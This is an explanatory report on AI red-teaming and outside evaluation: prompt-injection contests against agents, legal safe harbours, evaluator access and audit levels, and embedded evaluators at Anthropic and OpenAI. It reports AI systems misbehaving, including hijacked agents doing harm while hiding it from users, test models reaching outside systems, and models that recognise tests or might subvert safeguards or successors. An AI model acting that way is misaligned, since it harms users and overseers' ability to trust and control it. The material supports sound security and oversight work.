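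The 2025 entrants tried to hijack agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Each scenario let them plant text in one place, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an entrant had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in the final reply to the user. In most scenarios, software checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

Entrants saw more than a real attacker normally would. They could read the whole conversation up to the attack, knew which action they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had already used, though not the tools' full definitions. The organisers hid the models' names. Attacks succeeded against every model at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using tools were more vulnerable than those writing code.

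Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because the entrants knew so much. They also warn against reading the figures as measures of security in real products. The organisers built the scaffolding themselves and simulated many of the tools' replies, so a success against Gemini 2.5 Pro shows little about the filters, connectors or permissions in a Google product. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

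The contests are moving closer to finished products. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds between early 2026 and August, and has set up a three-week bounty for prompt injections against production agent harnesses, the scaffolding that companies use. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the relaunched arena in October, compared with $40,000 for the 2025 competition.

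### Why the totals do not compare

The published figures measure different things, so comparing Anthropic's four incidents with the competition's 8,648 successes does not show that outsiders find far more.

| Account | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Products tested | Over 100 |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 on competition scenarios | Under 4% |
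| OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour during internal use | Examples only |
| Anthropic | Incidents involving real outside systems | 4, in 7 test runs |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Successful attacks submitted | 8,648 |

Even within the competition, the success rate depends on how it is measured. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that entrants submitted for judging. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet at least one attempt succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios. A company choosing a model might prefer the 99.5% figure, but one whose product resembles any of those 13 scenarios should worry about the attempts that succeeded there.

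Successful attacks are not separate flaws either. The organisers removed exact copies but kept attacks that differed by a few words. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If the models share a single weakness, all 63 may exploit one flaw. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that such repetition can do practical harm, as training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack. EchoLeak, by contrast, counts as one vulnerability although several safeguards had to fail for it to work.

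Failed attacks are just as hard to aggregate. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts by the public, and warns that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed.

Selection biases what both internal red teams and outside researchers report. Microsoft published five case studies from more than 80 operations, and outsiders cannot tell how typical they are. OpenAI and Anthropic both described their failures after they had begun to fix them, though Anthropic had less choice about timing once it had notified the companies its models had attacked. Outside researchers publish what they can reach, what wins prizes and, if they sell security products, what attracts customers, so widely available agents get a great deal of attention and an internal tool like the one at Binance gets none. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke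 AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

These accounts show that internal teams and outside researchers each find flaws the other would probably miss, but not which group is better at finding them. No outsider could have searched Anthropic's transcripts, and Microsoft learned of EchoLeak from Aim Labs. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported failures, and they found the most serious ones in records of what their models had done during other work, not through staged attacks.

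### Testing the model or testing the system

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red-teaming concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the systems in which people use them. Red-teaming began as a way for armies to question their own plans, and Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have reduced it to attacking a model that is already built. They propose that one team examine the model while a broader group, including lawyers and specialists in the product's field, examines the system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. Each group's findings would guide the other's work.

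The Anthropic incidents fit this criticism well. More attacks on the models' prompts would not have revealed that the test machines had internet access. Someone might have uncovered the misunderstanding in minutes by asking Anthropic and Irregular, before the tests, which of them was responsible for blocking the connection.

The criticism that testers neglect systems goes too far as a description of the whole field. Majumdar and colleagues do not measure how testers divide their time, and one of the sources they cite for this neglect is Microsoft's report, from a team that already attacks complete products. The government testers who examined ChatGPT Agent also attacked a complete product. The criticism is fairer when applied to the largest published efforts, GPT-Red and the 2025 competition, which produced enormous numbers of attacks, nearly all testing how a model responds to planted text.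 The proposed remedy is also vague in places. It is sensible to ask at the outset whether a product needs AI, but an outsider could hardly check whether a company had asked seriously.

The main argument for testing models is that others can repeat the tests and compare the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who want more testing of systems, grant that benchmarks make it easy to compare models on the same data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that such comparisons help users judge the risks of the models they might adopt. A model is also used in thousands of products, so making it more resistant to attack helps all of them. Tests of a finished system are harder to reuse because a connector may change within a week.

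The tests are less repeatable than this suggests, however. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed 62 successful attacks three times against each of three leading models. The attacks worked in 67% of trials on the model they had originally worked on, and in 12% of trials on the other two. Results also depended on how many tries the attacker had. Against the same three models, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time on the first try, but 8% to 17% of the time within 15 tries.

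Jain and colleagues also measured how much the scaffolding matters by holding a competition in March and April 2026. Every entrant used the same small open-weight model and could change only the software around it. Attack success differed by 26.5 percentage points between the defenders' versions. In the separate test of three leading models with identical scaffolding, the best and worst differed by about nine points. The two experiments used different models and rules, so the figures are only roughly comparable, and neither involved a commercial product. Still, a ranking of models alone could mislead a customer whose supplier has built weak scaffolding around a strong model.

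The competition also shows that tests of scaffolding can be repeatable. Its organisers fixed the model, the tasks and the rules for success, and released the entrants' scaffolding so that others could rerun it. Outsiders cannot run such tests on a commercial product whose scaffolding is secret, but its maker can. OpenAI, for example, tried one attack on GPT-5.6 with and without the filters' blocking. If companies published such comparisons for each new version, customers could see whether the model or the software around it had changed.

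## Proposals for legal protection and graded access

An outsider who attacks a commercial AI product to find its flaws usually breaks the company's terms of service, which forbid attempts to get past safeguards. The terms allow the company to close the tester's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to close the accounts of researchers who act in good faith or sue them.

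The group knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had investigated plagiarism by Midjourney's image generator, and the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning. Suspensions without refunds soon cost researchers hundreds of dollars, and a company can also block their credit cards and email addresses.

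The legal risk to outside testers is harder to judge. American law lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or who gets around technical protections on copyrighted work. OpenAI has argued in court that the New York Times's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

### Two promises

The first promise is a legal safe harbour. The company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive the terms that forbid it, and vouch for the researcher if somebody else sued. Under the second, which Longpre and colleagues call a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and restore any account it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop testing if they came across other people's data.

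In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic each decided for themselves what counted as good-faith research, so either could withdraw legal protection from research it disliked. Longpre and colleagues wanted the decision to rest on the researcher's conduct, which a court could examine afterwards. Under that standard, a criminal posing as a researcher would not be protected.

A company can ban a researcher's account long before any court case, and it cannot easily tell researchers from criminals by their prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profits vet researchers, give them access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. The alternative is an independent appeal after a suspension, which requires less preparation but leaves the researcher without an account in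 the meantime.

Heavy testing of moderation layers can lead to stricter treatment of the tester's account. A technical safe harbour would exempt the account from this, but the tester could then no longer test the account checks.

Neither promise lets researchers see anything new. They could send more prompts without fear, but they still would not know which part of a product had withheld an answer. Longpre and colleagues themselves complain about this difficulty.

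### What companies have adopted

OpenAI read a draft of the proposal and extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the authors found the new scope unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection.

HackerOne runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) for other businesses. In January 2026, it published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard terms that any of its customers can choose to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts them commits to exempt good-faith AI research from its terms of service and not to take legal action over it. HackerOne's announcement listed Anthropic as a customer but named no adopters.

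No company can promise researchers that they won't be prosecuted. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges over good-faith security research, as CyberScoop notes in its report on HackerOne's terms. A later administration could change that policy, and Longpre and colleagues think protection from criminal liability may require a statute.

HackerOne's terms also cover only systems that the adopter owns or controls, which is a serious gap for scaffolding. If Anthropic adopted them, a researcher testing Claude's Slack connector would have Anthropic's promise but not Slack's. If the connector passed requests on to another AI service, the researcher might not know whose permission to ask for.

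The companies' bounty programmes cover flaws in scaffolding more fully than problems with model outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI began paying for reports of safety problems that are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers planted text that hijacks an agent, risks from MCP connectors, and ways around account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for those. Anthropic has a HackerOne programme for flaws in its infrastructure and code, which excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers; it asks researchers to report those by email. It also lists a bounty for flaws in its classifiers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines and sends complaints about content elsewhere.

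A bounty programme may not include a safe harbour. OpenAI's announcement offers rewards but no protection from lawsuits or bans, and it requires anyone testing connectors to obey the terms of the other companies involved. Under its bounty policy, Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow its rules are acting in good faith, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether they are. Longpre and colleagues wanted this kind of clause removed.

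OpenAI also requires a hijacking attack to work at least 50% of the time. The rule keeps its staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. If an attacker sends ten employees a planted email that works 20% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so it would have been a borderline case.

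An attack like EchoLeak fits OpenAI's rules well because it uses planted text to make an assistant leak data. A gap like the one in Copilot's audit log does not, since it involves neither planted text nor stolen data. A researcher who found such a gap in an OpenAI product would depend on OpenAI accepting it as a special case.

### Getting a report to everyone who needs it

Researchers who have permission to test must still report any flaws they find to the right people. In 2025, many of the researchers behind the safe-harbour proposal called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than security vulnerabilities, and coordination between the organisations that receive reports. The FLARE-AI team then surveyed 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built its own reporting tool.

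The survey found little agreement on what a report should contain. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form for MITRE's collection of attacks on AI systems had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the team that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version and whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. A report that "Claude" leaked a document could therefore concern any of dozens of deployed systems with different tools and filters.

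FLARE-AI, a form for reporting flaws, has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and shows reporters only the questions relevant to their case. It produces a file that other software can read and suggests who should receive it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. Reporting to several organisations matters because an attack on one system often works on others, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

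Criminals could target a shared reporting system because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to them. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, and the reporter chooses where each one goes. At its release in July 2026, the tool was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and its makers had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs. They also left for future work the flaws that spread through a chain of suppliers. Scaffolding has many such flaws. The Dragos decoys, for example, led to inference providers that the affected users may never have heard of.

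### What "appropriate" access means in Europe

Evaluators invited by a company have a contract, so they do not need a safe harbour in the same way, but they struggle to get enough access to reach a sound conclusion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but does not specify what an evaluator should receive under each.

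*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these three phrases into three Access Levels. Each level combines what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them, and how long they have.

At AL1, which the authors equate with best practice, evaluators can query the model, read its reasoning, try versions trained without refusals, and switch the filters on or off. They receive the system prompt, a description of the model's tools and permissions, and information about how the filters work and perform, and they have at least 20 business days. AL2, the state of the art, also lets them train the model further and see the probabilities it assigns to words, the filters' responses to each test, and the settings for connectors and data access. AL3 adds full access to the model's internals and filters,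 the design of the agent software, complete internal test reports, and more time.

Charnock and colleagues call the model access at AL1 black-box, but it allows much more than sending inputs and reading outputs. With the filter switch alone, a tester could tell which of the two invented products with the same 2% failure rate had the weaker model.

A switch would not reveal every fault in a filter. An evaluator would need to see the filter's response to each request to recognise configuration gaps like those UK AISI found at OpenAI, and that information is available only at AL2.

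Charnock and colleagues believe that leading companies could provide AL2 now, and cite the access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes. Using past practice to define the state of the art keeps the standard realistic, but also ties it to what companies have chosen to offer. They acknowledge that they know only about arrangements that companies or evaluators have disclosed, that the code is open to interpretation, and that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the code.

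In practice, the time evaluators get falls short even of AL1. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. But if they have longer, the company may change the model while they are still working on it.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

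An Access Level describes what a company gives an evaluator. In the same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far everyone else can rely on an audit's result. They apply to audits of whole companies, including systems that only employees use.

| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss | Ready, as the authors saw it in January 2026 |
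|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between a company's documents and its practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Faults outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods unknown to the auditors | Possibly late 2027 |

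The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain, and they assumed heavy investment soon when they set the last two dates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for companies with frontier systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for companies with the most advanced systems.

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they rely heavily on statements from the company. If such an audit of Grok had been under way on 7 July 2025, xAI could have handed over its prompt file in good faith without knowing that other code was adding old instructions to it. At AAL-2, auditors rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves, and they check that the systems they examine are the ones in use. One of their methods is a statistical signature that identifies the model. A signature designed to ignore changes in the prompt would have missed xAI's fault, because the model itself had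 not changed that night.

Brundage and colleagues explain well why a sound test of one component can mislead. Under "configuration drift", they list changes that can alter a product's behaviour while its model stays the same, including changes to system prompts, filters, retrieval sources, tools and memory. They also warn that components that are safe separately can be unsafe when combined.

They therefore want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as management, while software would continuously monitor things that change quickly. Deciding which changes matter is difficult, as it is for customers who re-approve connectors. If every change counted, an assistant with several connectors would rarely have a valid audit.

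### Which parts each level would open

The table applies both schemes to the six parts of a deployed system. "Silent" means that the level's definition does not name the part, though an evaluator might still obtain it under a general phrase such as "system settings". Each level includes the access granted at lower levels of the same scheme.

| Level | Retrieval | Tools | System prompt | Moderation | Memory | Logs |
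|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Silent | Tools and permissions | The prompt itself | On/off switch, design, performance | Silent | Silent |
| AL2 | Data-access settings | Connector settings | Nothing further | Response to each test | Silent | Silent |
| AL3 | How software filters outside sources | Design of agent software | How software builds the prompt | Full access, thresholds | Silent | Internal test transcripts; silent on users' records |
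| AAL-1 | Silent | Silent | Silent | On/off switch, overview | Silent | Silent |
| AAL-2 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Removal and study of all safeguards | Silent | Samples from training and testing; silent on users' records |
| AAL-3 | Any system on request | Any system on request | Any system on request | Any system on request | Any system on request | Detailed logs, continuous monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Deployment settings | Deployment settings | Deployment settings | Deployment settings | Deployment settings | Tamper-evident logs |

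Both schemes cover moderation in the most detail, probably because filters block dangerous answers from capable models. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for measuring dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and an assistant's saved notes have little bearing on those. But if regulators adopted the Access Levels as the general definition of "appropriate", a company could provide everything in AL3 without letting anyone test its product's memory.

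Brundage and colleagues name memory as a source of drift, but an auditor gains a clear right to examine it, or the records of what real users asked and received, only at AAL-3, which they consider very difficult today. An AAL-2 auditor with samples of training and testing logs would have had no particular reason to notice that Copilot was leaving files out of its audit records.

Both schemes are written for companies that build the most capable models. They might not cover a business that runs a connector, an inference provider that handles other companies' prompts, or a firm like Binance that uses AI tools internally.

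### Secrets, customers and staff time

Companies have reasons to refuse this access. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A model stripped of its safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack, and a list of a filter's weaknesses would help any criminal who stole it. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely but treat them as a real drawback of deeper access.

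Giving outside testers access also takes staff time. Employees must prepare documents, set up secure systems and answer questions, often just before a release, and companies may lack people who know how to do this safely. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce the work, but for a start-up that sells an assistant built on someone else's model, a million-dollar audit might still cost more than the product earns.

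Casper and colleagues, who argued against relying on black-box tests, also proposed technical, physical and legal ways to limit these risks. One technical option is an interface that lets an evaluator run tests on the model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers. A newer option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the evaluator cannot copy the model and the company cannot read the tests. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

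Some material is too sensitive to share even through a special interface, but evaluators can study it at a supervised site. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, a small group that sees confidential documents but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Evaluators might use computers issued by the company, with accounts that expire and records of every file they open. The company should not be able to watch the tests, since it could then prepare its product for them.

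Where technology and supervision cannot prevent a leak, contracts can require confidentiality and make the evaluator liable. They can also provide a mediator for disputes over access. But a contract can also stop the evaluator from publishing an embarrassing result. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors publish a redacted report while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, receives the full one.

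These measures answer the objection about trade secrets fairly well, especially for scaffolding. Evaluators can view a filter's response to one request or a list of connector settings without taking a copy, and either reveals much less than a model's weights would. Privacy is harder to protect, because a clean room keeps the company's secrets from leaking but still exposes customers' conversations to any outside evaluator who reads the logs there.

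A company could avoid most of that problem by giving evaluators complete records of their own test accounts: the text the model received, the documents it retrieved, each tool call, each filter decision and each memory entry. Those accounts would contain nobody else's data. For almost any test the evaluators ran, the records would show which part had failed, but not how many real customers the same fault had affected. To count those customers, the company could search its logs using a method the evaluators chose and report only the totals, as long as the evaluators could check the search.

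### The industry's terms and the governments' guidance

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, accepts that outsiders can find problems internal teams miss. Its report on third-party assessments describes three uses for them: checking a developer's own tests, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The Forum insists that these assessments complement internal work and do not replace it.

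The Forum is much more cautious about access than Brundage and colleagues. It wants companies to provide "only the minimum information necessary", and wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. Requiring that proof is reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues also want strict security. The limit on information is harder to judge because it depends on who decides what is necessary. If the company decides, an assessor cannot ask about a part that nobody has mentioned, such as the safeguard in Fable 5 that originally gave users no sign when it acted.

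The Forum's own report contains a good argument for giving assessors more access. It says that documents describe how a company intended a system to work, which may differ from how it runs in practice, and that repeating a company's tests often turns up subtle errors. An assessor needs more than documents to find either problem. The report describes what member companies do or are considering, but does not commit any of them to a particular level of access.

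The guidance governments have agreed on so far is narrower than these proposals. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators who run automated tests of models. The network is made up of public bodies that test AI, and its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guide leaves out red-teaming and tests of agents, and does not set out what access companies should grant.

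Some of its advice would still improve tests of deployed systems. Evaluators should keep full logs, including the model's version, the company that served it and every relevant setting, because two providers can offer the same model with different capabilities. They should also record whether the safeguards were on or off. An evaluator at AL1 can do this because they can turn the safeguards on and off themselves, but a researcher with an ordinary account can record only that nobody has told them of any change.

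## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

In September 2026, several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged every leading developer to do this and committed Anthropic to it whatever the others decided. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check that a company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. He cited the precedent of banking, where a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

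Evaluators had usually received much less access. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the non-profit METR (2026) received benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee from Anthropic. It could also test the model for ten business days, half the minimum in Charnock and colleagues' lowest Access Level. METR drafted the published summary, which Anthropic could then edit.

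### Testing before the model is finished

Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the procedures around the model, including whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs. A model may also recognise that somebody is testing it, which makes good behaviour in the test less reassuring. Apollo's main example is the incident in which OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems. It arose during development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

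Holz adds in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified such incidents. Anthropic came across its fourth incident while gathering records for METR, so an outsider's request for evidence had already proved useful before any outside evaluator was placed inside the company.

Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, which is about models more than products. Placing evaluators inside a company earlier would not help them find faults that appear after release, when a connector gains a new tool or an assistant saves a planted memory. Evaluators would need to stay after release or come back to find those faults.

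### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the companies. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Miles Brundage and Stephen Casper, who had both earlier proposed deeper audits. Several others lead organisations that want this kind of access, so the letter is partly a negotiating position.

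The letter sets five minimum conditions. Evaluators should be independent, with no ownership ties to the company, no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on their findings. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them reveal where they disagree with each other or with its staff. Evaluators should be able to describe their methods and terms, speak directly to the company's board, and publish their evidence as well as their findings. The company could redact material only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.

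The other two conditions concern retaliation and access. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their report is critical. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The letter makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

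The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's own standard, as an example of how to write such conditions down. METR, SecureBio and the research non-profit Transluce had already begun to use it. Evaluators can also use AEF-1 when they report the conditions they worked under. Neither the letter nor the standard binds a company that has not agreed to it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over the publication of evaluators' findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence".

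Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the team equipment and office space but kept the power to require some redactions. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), describes the team's access as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and says that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

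OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards.
- METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will review the company's internal tests for faults such as deception.
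- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

The table's details about OpenAI come mostly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the company statements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six from METR | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
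| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems open | Internal tools and systems, nearly as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records, tests and monitoring systems, varying by assessor |
| Payment | None to METR for its first assessment; free use of models | None to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it; METR can disclose that it happened | OpenAI can request it; Apollo and Transluce can explain its effect |
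| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, with no veto for Anthropic over the risk analysis | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

On paper, Anthropic comes closer to meeting the letter's condition on access, and OpenAI does well on the number of organisations. Transluce's complete, unredacted findings also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to that committee.

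Both companies can cut more than the letter would allow. In METR's first assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and Transluce's agreement allows redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information". A company's internal documents are non-public almost by definition. Apollo's terms usefully bar OpenAI from asking for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. But the evidence behind an unfavourable finding may also be confidential, and the public could not tell whether OpenAI had asked for a cut to protect confidential information or to hide the finding.

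The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Apollo argues for embedding evaluators partly on the grounds that a model can do harm inside a company before anyone outside knows about it. Transluce can test at least one such model, but it can report its findings only to OpenAI and the board committee.

Unlike the other evaluators' work, Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to OpenAI, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but Goodfire turned the idea down. The work may well make models safer, but hiring a specialist to improve a product does not provide an independent assessment of it.

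### Narrower access than Altman promised

Transluce, one of the participants in OpenAI's programme, writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", which is the clearest evidence that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing capable partners when nobody was forcing it to. He thinks the programme may satisfy a looser promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In its announcement, OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the Accord and, Mowshowitz notes, does not mention Altman's pledge.

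In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. For Apollo, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

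These limits matter especially for faults in scaffolding. A tester with the source code may still not know which monitors engineers no longer rely on, or that two teams each think the other is responsible for blocking internet access. An internal message or a chance conversation could reveal either problem.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it in some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a filter was off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If the logs are incomplete, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say only that it refused and how this limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over what Apollo can report from employees when the records are worst.

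OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI is only partly right about standards, because Transluce is using AEF-1 for this project. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which gives some support to the claim that these are first steps.

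### METR's redacted assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first large report from METR's work inside Anthropic. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report shows what an evaluator could publish under such terms, though it does not address product security. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates the work from 12 August to 29 October. Because the work began before Amodei's pledge, it is only a partial test of the October arrangement.

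METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

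METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material that METR saw but could not describe. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

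The redacted material may have done little to narrow METR's main estimate, which is about as uncertain as the estimate from published benchmark scores. METR's preferred analysis of a published index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, finds that Anthropic's scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. In its overall judgement, METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The redacted material was probably more important for the 80% figure, because benchmark scores show how fast models are improving but not why. METR also notes that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's reading.

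The terms did let METR disagree with Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had been able to edit METR's text two months earlier.

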